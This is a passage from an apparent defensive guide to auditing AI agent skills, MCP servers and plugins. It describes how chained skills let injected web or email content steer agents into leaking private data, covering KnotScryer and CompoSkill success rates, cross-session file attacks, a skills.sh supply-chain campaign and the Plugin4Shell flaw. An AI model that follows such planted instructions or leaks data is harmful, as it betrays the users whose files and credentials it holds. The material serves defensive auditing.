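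An MCP server can offer many tools, so an auditor needs to take the union of those tools' capabilities before checking the server together with other components. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) found that 370 of 1,360 servers (27.2%) had at least one tool that could be used in an attack. Some servers had all the tools needed for a complete attack without a second component.

### What a union cannot show

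A union of capabilities does not show whether data can pass from one component to another, and a scanner that requires evidence of such a link reports far fewer problems. In *Scan Before You Install*, Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues (2026) applied such a scanner to 1,587 skills from popular GitHub repositories and found two harmful combinations. This count comes from a different collection and is not directly comparable with SkillReact's 22.25% of pairs, and the scanner may have missed some combinations. But the gap is so wide that an auditor should treat a flagged union as a reason to look for a link.

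The labels also don't show which files a component reads or where it sends data. This matters most for "expense-report", which would fail the company's rule on its own. The capabilities in its inventory match six of SkillReact's ten patterns: data exfiltration, environment exfiltration, credential theft, the lethal trifecta, privilege escalation and lateral movement. But submitting expenses requires reading the receipts, using the key and contacting the accounting service. The rule cannot distinguish these actions from the diagnostic log, the part an auditor would object to.

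SkillReact would have excluded "expense-report" from the pairs, along with the other 869 skills that matched a pattern alone. If a company makes an exception and installs it anyway, the install-time check becomes much less useful. Step 3 will not report the six patterns again, because the union already contains them. Step 5 skips any pattern that one member of a pair satisfies alone. It will therefore not report those six when the user adds a skill that reads tax returns, even though "expense-report" could provide a way to send the returns out.

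More specific labels would help. Using the objects and destinations already in the inventory, the auditor could record "read receipts" instead of "read files", and "send to the accounting service" instead of "connect out". A rule could then forbid the combination of reading tax returns and sending data to any address outside the company. Without the log, "expense-report" would pass this rule if its accounting service is on the company's list. The current version, with the log, would fail as soon as the session also contained the tax skill. But the "expense-report" script accepts any folder, so the label "read receipts" is accurate only if the host restricts the script to the receipts folder.

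## Tracing data and instructions between components

If one skill reads contracts and another posts to the team chat, the two can leak a contract only if something carries its text from the first skill to the second. In an agent session, the language model can do this, because it reads what one component returns and may copy part of it into a call to another. Li, Fu and colleagues call this step a handoff.

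Most handoffs between components are what the user wants. *Tools* (2026), a page of the Model Context Protocol specification, gives the example of a shopping server that creates a basket and returns its identifier as ordinary text. To add an item, the model has to copy the identifier into its next call, and it could copy a password in the same way. In the agents that Li and colleagues describe, the host checks whether the agent may use each skill, but not whether one skill's output may go into another.

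### Data going out and text coming in

An auditor has to look for paths that carry private data to an outside destination, as when a contract ends up in the team chat, and paths that lead from untrusted text to a powerful action. Li and colleagues found a path of the second kind in two ClawHub skills that the registry had labelled clean. One skill inspects projects on the code-hosting site GitLab, and the other installs and runs projects. Text that a stranger posted in a public GitLab issue could lead the agent to install and run a project of the stranger's choice.

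The auditor asks whether each recipient of outgoing private data should have it, and whether the writer of any incoming outside text should have any influence over the agent's actions.

Many leaks involve the movement of both data and instructions. *Parasites in the Toolchain* describes a sequence in which the agent reads a stranger's text, collects private data because of it, and sends the data out. Of the 12,230 MCP tools in that study, 1,062 (8.7%) could play a part in such a sequence. Simon Willison calls the underlying combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. SkillReact has a pattern with the same name, but it replaces untrusted content with access to credentials, so a match doesn't show that an outsider could influence the agent. A Model Context Protocol blog post on tool annotations (2026) treats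 this risk as a property of the whole session, because users routinely combine tools from several servers.

A tool that fetches web pages can supply two of the three parts by itself, because it sends a request to whatever address the model gives it and returns text that a stranger may have written. Hou, Zhao and Wang (2026) use such a tool as their main example in *Unsafe by Flow*. They analysed the code of 15,452 MCP servers for unsafe flows in either direction and confirmed 118 such flows in 87 servers.

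The specification requires servers to sanitise what their tools return, but few seem to do so. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that 132 of the tools it examined (92.3%) passed outside data to the model unsanitised. Filtering is also difficult, because a harmful instruction can be an ordinary sentence.

The MCPSEC detector read only the tools' names, descriptions and argument lists, but it identified 94 of the 95 tools that tests had confirmed as vulnerable. An auditor can therefore find many untrusted inputs without seeing the code. This helps with remote servers that have no public code, which made up 16.0% of the 18,770 servers in the official MCP registry.

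*Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) defines an unsafe flow as one that runs from a source to a sensitive operation without passing through a sanitiser. The paper calls such a flow necessary but not sufficient for an attack on a skill, because the agent decides which command to run. Harm can also occur in the agent's own shell without any flow inside the skill.

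### Descriptions that affect other tools

A component can influence others without running, because one tool's description can contain instructions about another. *MCPTox* (2025), the benchmark of misleading tool descriptions, warns that an attacker can use a malicious description to exploit tools the user trusts. In *MCPXKIT* (2025), such attacks succeeded in more than 70% of runs. The researchers ran each case only ten times, on models that are now at least a year old, so the exact rate is a poor guide to current agents.

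*Les Dissonances* (2025) shows that a malicious tool can also interfere when it runs, by altering either the data another tool receives or that tool's result before the user sees it.

A tool's description can affect an agent's behaviour even if the tool never runs. Tracing outputs won't reveal this effect, because an unused tool has no output and may not appear in the log of tool calls. The auditor should read the descriptions of all installed components together and mark any sentence that concerns another component, the order of calls, or values to add to another tool's arguments. Some of these sentences will be legitimate, such as advice to fill in a form with one tool before submitting it with another. To test a doubtful sentence, the auditor can use a control run on an unrelated task and compare the calls to the other tools.

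MCP servers can also attach hints to a tool, for example that it only reads data or that it contacts outside parties. These hints help an auditor make a first map of possible paths, but hints from an untrusted server may be false.

### How KnotScryer finds a path

KnotScryer, the tool that Li and colleagues built, searches for harmful paths through skills that each look harmless. It works in four stages.

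First, it summarises each skill from its header, instructions and scripts. For each input and output, the summary lists the type of data, how sensitive it is, where it comes from and who can see it. It also lists the skill's effects, such as sending data or writing to memory, and whether they need authorisation. Each entry cites a file and passage and has a confidence score.

Second, KnotScryer connects an output *o* of one skill to an input *i* of another only if four conditions hold (⇔ means "exactly when" and ∧ means "and"):

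```
handoff(o, i) ⇔ Compatible(o, i) ∧ Observable(o)
                ∧ Controllable(i) ∧ Evidenced(o, i)
```

- **Compatible.** The input accepts the output's type of data. A table lists permitted conversions, such as using a web address as text.
- **Observable.** The agent can see the output. One ClawHub skill writes security findings to a local log that the agent doesn't see, so those findings can't pass to another skill through the agent.
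- **Controllable.** The agent can supply the input. Another skill needs a login token that the agent cannot provide, so no handoff can start it.
- **Evidenced.** The files of both skills support these claims. A guess based on a vague description isn't enough.

These conditions remove most connections. Among 1,062 popular skills, only 1.48% of the pairs with compatible types met the rest.

Third, KnotScryer follows data along the remaining connections under four policies. Each policy states where tracking starts, where the data must not arrive, and what makes a path safe:

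| Policy | Tracking starts at | Forbidden end point | What makes the path safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | Private or secret data, or data derived from it | Sending data outside without authorisation | Sanitising or declassifying the data, or explicit authorisation |
| Indirect prompt injection | Content from the internet or a third party | The agent's context or the execution of a task | Sanitising the content or isolating it from the context |
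| Code execution propagation | Code or commands | The shell or the execution of a task | Explicit authorisation |
| Fact poisoning | Manipulative content | Memory, settings or other lasting state | Sanitising the content or authorising the write |

The data exfiltration policy covers data that moves outward, and the other three policies cover material that moves towards something powerful. Under the data exfiltration policy, a path from a mailbox to a summarising skill is acceptable, but the path becomes a candidate chain if it continues to a skill that sends the summary outside without authorisation.

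The last stage verifies each candidate chain. KnotScryer first places a marker at the start of the chain and checks that it reaches the end without meeting a sanitiser or an authorisation step. The marker moves through the stored graph rather than a running agent, so this check would repeat any mistake in the summaries. A language model then judges whether a plausible task would connect all the steps, and it can reject chains but not add any.

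### How often agents completed the chains

Li and colleagues applied KnotScryer to 13,598 skills that ClawHub labelled clean on May 18, 2026, and found 612 chains. They then tested every chain with three agent hosts and three models. On average, the agents carried out 79.2% of the chains, but the rate depended heavily on the combination:

| Host | GLM-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
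| Hermes | 92.2% | 65.0% | 82.8% |
| OpenClaw | 71.7% | 92.3% | 51.1% |
| OpenCode | 93.0% | 68.0% | 96.9% |

The researchers attribute OpenClaw's lower average to a gateway that handles some skill calls and blocks certain network requests. That may explain the results with GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.5, but with Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenClaw had the highest rate of the three hosts. An organisation therefore has to test the combination of host and model it uses, because it can't predict its risk from either one alone.

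The 79.2% rate was measured under attack. The researchers controlled the outside content that the first skill in each chain read, and gave the agent a general task that used only that skill. They counted a chain as realised if the agent then ran the last skill. The figure is therefore not an estimate of how often these skills harm users, which also depends on how often hostile content reaches the skills.

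Each chain had up to two attempts with each combination, and one success was enough. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, then:

```
1 − (1 − p)² = 0.792
p            = 1 − √0.208 ≈ 0.54
```

The average success rate for a single attempt could be as low as 54%, but it would be higher if some chains work nearly every time and others almost never do. Li and colleagues call their rates lower bounds. This is correct for the share of chains that can ever work, because further attempts could only add successes.

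In one completed chain, an agent had one skill for reading email and another for sending it, and the user asked it to check the inbox and handle whatever was needed. A message from an outsider led the agent to send that person confidential contract amounts. When the researchers removed the sending skill and repeated the test, the agent refused. This supports the claim that the leak needed both skills, but it is a single case. For most of the 612 chains, the published results do not show whether the agent could have caused the same harm with the host's own tools.

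### What the comparison with simpler methods shows

Li and colleagues compared KnotScryer with two simpler methods using GLM-5.1. Agents realised 85.6% of KnotScryer's candidates. The first simpler method gives each skill risk labels and links any risky source to any risky destination, and agents realised 16.5% of its candidates. The second links skills whenever their data types match, and agents realised 18.2%.

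However, the rates come from different samples. For each simpler method, the researchers drew 500 random candidates from the 1,062 popular skills, because testing more combinations would have taken too long. KnotScryer's rate comes from all 612 chains in the full collection. In the popular subset it found only 13 chains, and agents realised all of them on at least one host, which is an easier standard than the average over three hosts used for the other methods.

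The comparison also suggests that KnotScryer misses many combinations. The label method produced 829,462 candidates among the popular skills. In the random sample, agents carried out 40.8% of candidates on Hermes and 1.6% on OpenCode. Even at the lower rate, agents would carry out about 13,000 of the full set, whereas KnotScryer found 13 chains. Either KnotScryer misses nearly all the combinations that agents can carry out, or the test counted some harmless sequences as successes.

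In a further experiment, dropping the condition that the agent can see the output raised the number of chains in the popular subset from 13 to 126. Agents carried out 40% of these, or about 50. The condition had therefore removed mostly false candidates, but also several dozen chains that worked, possibly because some summaries recorded visible outputs as hidden.

Li and colleagues do not claim to find every chain, so an empty report from KnotScryer is weak evidence that a set of skills is safe. Any path it does report deserves attention. The method is quick enough to repeat when the set changes. For the popular subset, building and searching the graph took about 98 seconds, not counting the skill summaries and the model's review.

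The researchers also checked the skills with Cisco's scanner, which examines them one at a time. In 84 of the 612 chains (13.7%), the scanner had labelled every skill safe, which is the best evidence that checking skills separately is not enough. In 522 it had labelled at least one skill unsafe, and in six the labels were incomplete. Someone who removed every flagged skill would have broken about 85% of the chains, but would not have known that the chains existed and might have lost many useful skills.

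### Forming a chain and completing the harm

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CompoSkill*, distinguish between an agent that connects the skills in a risky sequence and one that completes the harm. Their benchmark has 380 work tasks for 76 occupational roles, such as jobs in finance, law and system administration. Each task comes in a clean version and two attacked versions. In the main test, the attacker knew the user's role but not which skills were installed. The table gives the results for chains of three skills:

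| Model | Nanobot: chain formed | Nanobot: harm completed | OpenClaw: chain formed | OpenClaw: harm completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 25.8% | 15.2% | 13.4% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 54.3% | 25.4% | 39.9% | 36.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 64.1% | 45.6% | 48.2% | 45.8% |
| LongCat-2.0 | 44.3% | 28.4% | 35.0% | 34.5% |

About four in ten of the chains that formed on Nanobot stopped before the harmful last step, compared with only about one in twenty on OpenClaw. An auditor who sees an agent pass private data to a skill that sends data therefore can't count on the agent to stop before sending it.

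These rates are mostly well below KnotScryer's 79.2%. The two studies used different models, skills and methods of searching for chains. CompoSkill's search used only marketplace metadata, while KnotScryer also examined the skills' files and verified each candidate. KnotScryer's measure is also closer to "chain formed", since it required the last skill to run.

The harm rate also varied with the length of the chain. With DeepSeek-V4 on Nanobot, it averaged 35.2% for two skills and 55.4% for three, then fell to 37.8%, 33.6% and 21.8% for four, five and six. An audit that checks only direct handoffs between a sensitive source and a dangerous destination would therefore miss important paths that have one ordinary skill in between.

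Single-skill scanners reduced the number of chains that agents formed but didn't eliminate them. In one test on Nanobot, agents formed 63.2% of the chains without a scanner. After the researchers removed every skill that a scanner flagged, the rate was 40.8% with Cisco's scanner, 36.8% with OpenClaw's SkillsGuard and 31.6% with NVIDIA's SkillSpector. The paper calls the skills "scanner-passing" because they had all passed ClawHub's own audit, but these three scanners still flagged some of them.

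### Handoffs through saved files

KnotScryer does not cover channels that bypass the model's step-by-step decisions, such as shared folders and environment variables. Saved files can also carry data or instructions from one session to the next. In *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition*, Liao, Pan and colleagues (2026) built 270 cases in which one skill influences a file and another skill uses it in a later session. They cleared the conversation between the two sessions but kept the files.

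Across seven models, the intended harm occurred in 64.7% of runs, and in 50.2% of runs it occurred through the saved file as planned. In 53.0% of runs, the agent completed the user's tasks and the harm still occurred. The attacker controlled both skills in these tests, so the rates don't apply to pairs of benign skills. But the results show that starting a new session doesn't remove an influence already in a file.

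The files carried instructions, private data that the later task was not permitted to use, or false facts. False facts most often produced a complete chain, in 61.0% of runs. For example, one skill might record an open problem as solved, and a later skill might repeat the claim to customers. An auditor who searched saved files only for commands would miss such false claims.

Liao and colleagues also tested a defence that shows which task and skills produced a saved file when the agent opens it. A second model then reviews certain actions before the agent takes them. In three agent settings, the harm rate fell from 69.5% to 10.9%, while the share of completed tasks rose from 79.6% to 87.5%. GPT-5.4 both reviewed the actions and judged the results, so the test may have missed harms that it tends to overlook.

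### "web-reader" beside "expense-report"

Suppose a user who already has "expense-report" installs an invented skill called "web-reader". It contains one script, `fetch.py`, which downloads a page and prints its text:

```
---
name: web-reader
description: Fetches a web page and returns its text.
---
Run scripts/fetch.py with the address of the page.
Use the text it prints to answer the user.
```

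The description mentions no other component, so it shows no sign of trying to change how the agent uses "expense-report". The auditor then tests possible handoffs in both directions. Page text could influence which folder the agent gives to `report.py`. The totals or the accounting key could also end up in a page address, and the website's owner would receive them.

| Condition | Page text to the folder argument | Totals to a page address | Accounting key to a page address |
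|---|---|---|---|
| Types match | Yes, page text can name a folder | Yes, an address can contain numbers | Yes, an address can contain text |
| Agent can see the output | Yes, `fetch.py` prints it | Yes, `report.py` line 7 prints the totals | No, the key stays inside the script |
| Agent can control the input | Yes, it chooses the folder | Yes, it chooses the address | Yes, it chooses the address |
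| Evidence supports both ends | Yes, web-reader's SKILL.md and `report.py` line 3 | Yes, `report.py` line 7 and web-reader's SKILL.md | No, nothing in the files shows the key being printed |
| Handoff possible | Yes | Yes | No |

Passing page text into the folder argument falls under the indirect prompt injection policy. A page could lead the agent to run `report.py` on a folder the user never mentioned, which would post totals to the accounting service and send a log to the skill's author. Putting totals into a page address falls under data exfiltration. Together, these two steps can let a stranger's page make the agent total a private folder and send the result back to the stranger.

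The missing handoff for the key is only partly reassuring, because an agent with a shell could read the key from the environment without going through "expense-report". The table also depends on the current code, and adding a single line that prints the key for debugging would change the last column.

The auditor can break the loop in several places. Removing "web-reader" would work, but the user could no longer use it for other tasks. Limiting it to approved websites would block most strangers' pages but make the skill much less useful. Restricting `report.py` to the receipts folder would protect other folders, but a page could still cause an unwanted submission. Filtering instructions out of page text is unreliable.

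Both handoffs are easiest to prevent at the session level. The host can make "web-reader" unavailable whenever "expense-report" is in use, which causes little inconvenience because adding up receipts rarely requires a web page. Li and colleagues suggest the same kind of separation for the chains they found. The host must also disable its own tools for fetching pages in sessions that use "expense-report", and the two kinds of session shouldn't share a working folder, since a saved file could carry the totals or a page's instructions from one to the other.

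Some users will need both skills in the same session, perhaps to look up an exchange rate for a foreign receipt. If the agent has already read a page, the host should ask for approval before running `report.py` and show the folder and both destinations. Once the totals are in the session, the host should also ask before fetching any page and show the full address. Expenses come up about once a month, so these requests would be rare enough for the user to read them.

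To test the separation, the auditor can use fake receipts and a mock website whose page contains a harmless request to total a second test folder. The agent should be unable to run both skills in one session, and the mock website should never receive a total. The auditor should first run the test several times without the separation. If the agent never follows the page's request in those runs, passing the test with the separation in place doesn't show that the separation works, because the agent might have refused the request anyway.

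## Keeping an approval valid after updates

An audit covers the exact files the auditor examined, as they were on that day. If the author of "expense-report" adds a line to `report.py` the next morning, the approval still describes the old script. Several other things can also change, most of them without altering a single file in the skill's folder:

- **The component.** Its author, or anyone who takes over its repository, publishes new files.
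- **Its dependencies.** A library gets a new release, and the next installation picks it up unless the author has pinned the old one, which few do.
- **Remote content.** The component sends the agent to a web page, and the page's owner rewrites it.
- **The tool list of an MCP server.** The operator of a remote server adds a tool or rewords a description without touching the user's machine.
- **The agent host.** An update changes which actions need approval, or how the host installs plugins.
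- **The model.** A new model follows an instruction that the previous one refused.

### Skills that turned harmful after gathering installs

In July 2026, skills distributed through skills.sh stole developers' credentials. They imitated the skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and were harmless when they first appeared on skills.sh. *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, the original disclosure from Zenity Labs at the security company Zenity, describes how they changed.

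| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2 | A new account copies Paperclip's whole repository under a similar name |
| July 5 | skills.sh shows the first installs, and the skill files are still unchanged copies |
| July 6 | Harmful code enters the repository, outside the skill files |
| July 11 | Harmful instructions enter a setup document that the skills refer to |
| August 2 | The platforms remove the skills after Zenity's report |

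An auditor who read the skill files on July 8 would have correctly found nothing wrong with them. Three days later, the same names led to different instructions. The main skill files still described legitimate tasks, so a second audit that compared only SKILL.md could have missed the change.

The family had more than 1.7 million installs by August 2, but that isn't the number of victims. The registry counts installs, so one person with three machines can add three. Zenity also added together the counters of related skills. On July 11, the registry's trending list showed 46,600 installs for six of the skills and 7,800 for the leading one. Six times 7,800 is 46,800, so all six had nearly the same count, which suggests that people usually installed them as a set. Individual skills later reached nearly 300,000 each, which fits this explanation:

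```
1,700,000 / 6 ≈ 283,000 installations of the set
```

The number of users was probably lower still, and some of them installed the clean version. Installing a skill didn't necessarily trigger the harmful part. At first, the agent had to open the setup document, which it was supposed to do only when someone wanted to install or start Paperclip. Zenity does not know how many people lost data.

The same account published two packages on the Python Package Index, where others detected one in under two hours and the other within an hour. But the harmful skills stayed on skills.sh for 22 days. An organisation that relies on a registry to notice bad updates should find out whether anyone is checking its updates.

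After the removal, users still had to delete their copies by hand, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. To find those copies, an organisation needs a record of which version is on which machine. Zenity advises treating an agent and its machine as compromised if the malicious code ran, and replacing all credentials it could reach if nobody can rule out that the code ran.

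### Remote content that changes after review

In June 2026, the security firm AIR showed that a skill's behaviour can change even if its files stay the same. It built a skill that designed web pages for brands and referred the agent to online documentation for a design tool. AIR controlled the documentation page and changed it after the skill had passed review.

According to *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026), the skill's files contained no malicious code, and every scanner AIR tried marked the skill safe. AIR advertised the skill on Instagram. The firm, which sells security products, claims that the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. The demonstration collected only the user's email address. The weakness doesn't depend on AIR's figure, because a scan of a skill's files can't cover text that somebody writes later.

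Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, found the skill's file still publicly available in September. He notes that its instructions would have been good practice in a legitimate skill, and that the only problem was the address, which didn't belong to the design tool's maker. An auditor should therefore look up the official address of any product named in a skill rather than rely on the skill's links.

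If the page is genuine, the safest approach is to save the relevant text in the skill's folder, have the instructions refer to that copy, and block the agent from fetching the page. The text is then part of what the auditor approves. If a skill needs live information, such as exchange rates, the host should treat the page as untrusted data. The auditor can also compare the page with a saved copy every day, but the agent may read changed text before the next check, and the page may return different text to the agent than to the checker.

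### Version pins and content hashes

A version number is a weak way to identify what an auditor approved, because the author chooses it. The name of a branch, a line of development in a repository, is weaker still, because it normally points to whatever the author added last. Red Hat (2026) warns that someone who reinstalls a Claude Code plugin gets whatever is on the default branch at that moment. A marketplace can prevent this by pinning the plugin to a commit, an exact snapshot of the repository, so the auditor has to check whether the plugin is pinned.

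A commit's identifier is a 40-character hash computed from its contents and history. An auditor can also compute a hash of the installed files directly, which works for components from any source. The auditor stores the hash at approval, and the host or a small program recomputes it before each use:

```
at approval:  approved  = SHA256(all files in the folder)
before use:   installed = SHA256(all files in the folder)
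              stop if installed ≠ approved
```

The hash has to cover file names and every script and reference document. It should be calculated at installation and again before each use, because an agent with permission to write files can alter an installed skill. The approved hash should be stored where the agent's session can't write, because a component that could replace both its files and the stored hash would still pass the check.

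A matching hash shows that the files are the ones the auditor approved, but the auditor may have missed something in them. The hash also doesn't cover anything outside the folder. In AIR's demonstration, the skill's hash would have stayed the same when the firm changed the page.

Libraries need their own hashes. If the library in "expense-report" is a package called `receipt-tools` and the auditor examined version 1.4.2, the skill's list of dependencies could contain this line:

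```
receipt-tools==1.4.2 --hash=sha256:<value recorded at the audit>
```

Python's package installer, pip, then will not install a file with a different hash. The list also has to include every package that `receipt-tools` depends on.

### Plugin4Shell and the missing check

A pin protects a user only if the host checks what it has installed. On September 17, 2026, AIR disclosed that the coding agents Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI did not make this check for plugins, a flaw it named Plugin4Shell. The hosts requested the pinned commit but did not confirm that they had received it, so someone who controlled a plugin's repository could get them to install other code. The host would still show the approved version as installed.

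The flaw also affected people who had already installed a plugin. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) quotes AIR explaining that Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. When a marketplace moved its pin to a newer version, the host repeated the faulty installation without any user action.

The fix is to compare the commit in the plugin's folder with the pinned commit, and stop if they differ. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes this check as a single line of code. The check has to be in the host, so even a careful marketplace can't protect users of an unpatched agent.

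AIR had told the vendors in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared the firm's account with the vendors' public pages on September 27:

| Host | Status | Public record of the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179 | None in the release notes |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 | A changelog entry about verifying plugin commits |
| GitHub Copilot | No reported fix | None found |
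| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, because Google is retiring it | None |

GitHub responded that its own hosting platform blocks the names the attack relies on. The researchers replied that Copilot also accepts plugins hosted elsewhere, as ilSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports. Both statements can be true, and together they suggest that Copilot users could install plugins only from GitHub as a temporary measure. Google advises Gemini CLI users to move to its newer agent, Antigravity, which does not use this pinning system.

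OpenAI's changelog entry supports AIR's account of Codex. For Claude Code, the public evidence is AIR's report and the confirmation it says it received from Anthropic. AIR had working demonstrations against all four agents, but these don't show that criminals have used the flaw. The firm describes the whole attack chain as proven because it separately found 925 skills that outsiders had taken over from their original maintainers. Those takeovers make the danger more plausible, but they are not cases of Plugin4Shell.

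Host updates are easy to overlook when vendors don't announce what they fix. Many security tools recognise a known flaw by its CVE identifier, a public reference number, but Digital Matters found none for Plugin4Shell. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (2026) reports that the developer of OpenCode, another coding agent, fixed a flaw in September without an identifier or a security notice. The flaw could let a malicious MCP server run code on a Windows user's machine. An auditor therefore has to record the host's version number and compare it with researchers' reports, because a clean result from a vulnerability scanner may only mean that the flaw has no CVE identifier.

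*When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) recommends turning off automatic plugin updates where the host's verification is incomplete. This advice shouldn't apply to updates of the host itself, because Claude Code and Codex users get the missing check by updating the host.

### How often skills change

If every change cancels an approval, the review workload depends on how often skills change. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agent Skills Evolve*, studied the histories of 84,200 skills in 7,776 GitHub repositories. They started with repositories that had more than three stars and more than three uploads of changes between September 1, 2025 and April 23, 2026, then kept only skill files with more than three commits. The dataset has 750,898 commits, or about nine per skill if each commit counts once for every skill it changed.

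Excluding the commit that created the skill, that is about eight changes in under eight months. An organisation with 50 such skills could expect roughly 50 changes a month. The researchers removed skills with short histories, so most collections probably change much less often. Their filters, which also removed duplicates, reduced 296,051 candidates to 84,200. Even among the remaining skills, most had limited maintenance, and frequent changes were concentrated in a small group of complex skills closely tied to a particular project. An auditor can expect these complex skills to need the most attention.

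The organisation can keep the approved version and consider updates once a month, comparing the approved files directly with the proposed ones. It doesn't have to review the commits in between if nobody in the organisation runs those versions.

Most changes added to or refined existing content, and authors rarely reorganised a skill, so the difference between two versions is often short enough for an auditor to read in full. But the changes were mostly in the instructions, where a short edit can alter what the agent does. The most common aims were to improve what a skill does and to make agents more likely to find and load it. Changes that make agents more likely to load a skill can lead them to use it for tasks for which nobody has judged its access.

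An auditor shouldn't rely on an author's description of a change to decide whether it needs review. The researchers excluded commits whose messages mentioned things like typos or spelling, which is sensible in a study of maintenance, but in an audit a malicious author could use such a message to avoid review. Even honest security fixes need checking. When the researchers ran a scanner before and after security-related changes, the reported risk fell in only a small fraction of cases, though scanner verdicts are unreliable and some of the other changes may have worked.

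### Waiting before accepting an update

Some organisations hold back new releases for a few days so that others have time to find problems. GitHub has added this delay to a firewall for npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. Help Net Security's *GitHub’s npm package firewall can block brand-new versions before they install* (2026) reports that companies can set the waiting period, and that the firewall relies on the release date in the package's metadata.

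Waiting to install a release helps only if somebody examines it in the meantime, so waiting is more useful for popular libraries than for skills. In the skills.sh campaign, a one-day delay would have been enough to avoid the two Python packages, because others detected them within hours. The skills stayed up for 22 days after they became harmful, so a week's delay wouldn't have stopped them.

It also delays repairs. When an update fixes a flaw that attackers could already be using, the auditor should review the update immediately or disable the component until the review is done. Pinning causes the same delay, because a pinned library keeps its known flaws until someone changes the pinned version.

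### Which changes require a new check

A hash mismatch should suspend the approval automatically, but the auditor doesn't have to repeat the whole audit every time. The checks depend on what has changed:

| Change | How to detect it | What to check again | For "expense-report" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component files | The folder's hash differs | Changed lines, inventory, access needed for each task, affected sandbox tests | Any edit to SKILL.md or `report.py` |
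| Dependency | The package's version or hash differs | The library's changes, then a sandbox run | A new release of `receipt-tools` |
| Remote content | The page differs from the saved copy, or the files contain a new address | The new text, read as instructions | No such page at present |
| MCP tool list | The stored names, descriptions, arguments or hints differ | Inventory and possible handoffs to other components | Not applicable to a skill |
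| Repository owner | The publisher's account or the list of maintainers differs | Who the new owner is, and every change since | The skill and `receipt-tools` |
| Agent host | The version number or settings differ | Approval rules, isolation, verification of pins, main sandbox tests | Whether running the script still needs approval |
| Model | The model name or version in the host's log differs | All sandbox tests, especially those the old model refused | All six tasks in the test plan |

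For an MCP server, the host should check the tool list for changes each time it connects, sorting the entries first so that a different order doesn't cause an alarm. A remote server can change its code while the list stays the same, so this check can't replace limits on the data the server receives.

The auditor should rerun all the tests when the model changes, because the SkillAudit results differed so much between combinations of agent and model. If a provider can replace a model without changing its name, the auditor should also repeat the tests on a schedule.

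Suppose "expense-report" has passed its audit after the author removed the diagnostic log and pinned `receipt-tools`. The auditor would have stored a hash of the folder and one for each package. A month later, the author releases version 1.5.0 of the skill with a new pin for the library and this change to the description:

```
- Prepares an expense report from a folder of receipts.
+ Summarises receipts, invoices and bank statements.
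```

The folder's hash no longer matches, so the host keeps using the approved copy while the auditor compares the two versions. The new library needs another sandbox run with fake receipts to see whether it writes files or makes network connections. The new description needs a different test because, although `report.py` is unchanged, the agent may now load the skill when a user asks for a summary of bank statements. The script would then post the totals to the accounting service, which would be over-privileged because the user asked only for a summary. The auditor could accept the new library, keep the old description, and store the hash of that combination as the approved version.

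## Deciding what to approve and under which limits

By this point the auditor has an inventory, a judgement of which access each task needs, scanner verdicts, sandbox recordings and a list of possible handoffs. From these the auditor has to reach one of four decisions. The rules below apply in order, and the first one that fits decides the case:

1. **Reject** the component if there is good evidence of malice, such as concealed instructions or a fake credential that left the machine for no reason connected to the task.
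2. **Return it to the author** if it has a flaw that the author could repair, or access that no permitted task needs.
3. **Approve it with limits** if the tasks need access that could do serious harm, and tests show that the host can confine the component to that access. If the host can't, reject the component.
4. **Approve it** if the tasks need all of its access and misuse of that access would do little harm.

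The auditor treats an unknown as the worst plausible answer. If the auditor can't tell whether a library writes files, the host has to block file writes or the author has to explain what the library does. If the author doesn't reply, the organisation can repair its own copy, much as SkillScope rewrites skills automatically, but it then has to maintain that copy.

### Why malice, exposure and task need stay separate

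Many tools reduce their findings to one number. Suppose an auditor scores three invented components from 0 to 10, where 10 is worst, and takes the average:

| Component | Malice | Exposure | Unneeded access | Average | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay skill with a concealed instruction to insert paid links | 9 | 2 | 1 | 4 | Reject |
| Backup plugin from a known company | 0 | 10 | 2 | 4 | Approve with limits |
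| Calendar skill that carelessly uploads all contacts | 1 | 4 | 7 | 4 | Return to the author |

These three have the same average but call for different decisions. Different weights would separate them but produce ties elsewhere, because any weighted average lets a good result on one entry offset a bad one on another. For example, low exposure can offset a malicious author in the score, even though it doesn't make that author trustworthy.

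The risk score in mcp-sec-audit rated most attacks in a benchmark as low risk. The tool's individual findings are more useful, because it recommends a limit for each. If a server can run commands, for example, it recommends an option that stops programs from gaining extra privileges. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that such advice is generic, so the auditor still has to work out details such as which folders and addresses to permit.

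### Limits a host can enforce

Each limit makes a component less useful, so the auditor should impose only those that a finding calls for.

| Limit | Finding it answers | Cost in usefulness | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted folders | The component can reach files outside its task | The user has to move files into the permitted folder | Try to open a fake file beside the folder |
| Network allowlist | The component could send data to an address that no task needs | A service that changes its address stops working until someone updates the list | Contact one mock server on the list and one that is not |
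| Short-lived credential | The component reads a key that would be valuable if copied | Someone has to issue a key for each use, and the service has to support this | Use the key after it expires, and for an operation it should not allow |
| Separate sessions | Two components could pass data or instructions to each other | The user has to carry results across by hand | Put a unique phrase in one session and ask for it in the other |
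| Confirmation | Only some requests authorise the action | Interruptions, which users may stop reading | Refuse, and check that nothing happened |

Every test needs a control run in which the limit is off and the action succeeds. The first version of "expense-report" is a convenient control for the network allowlist because its script always contacts the author's log server.

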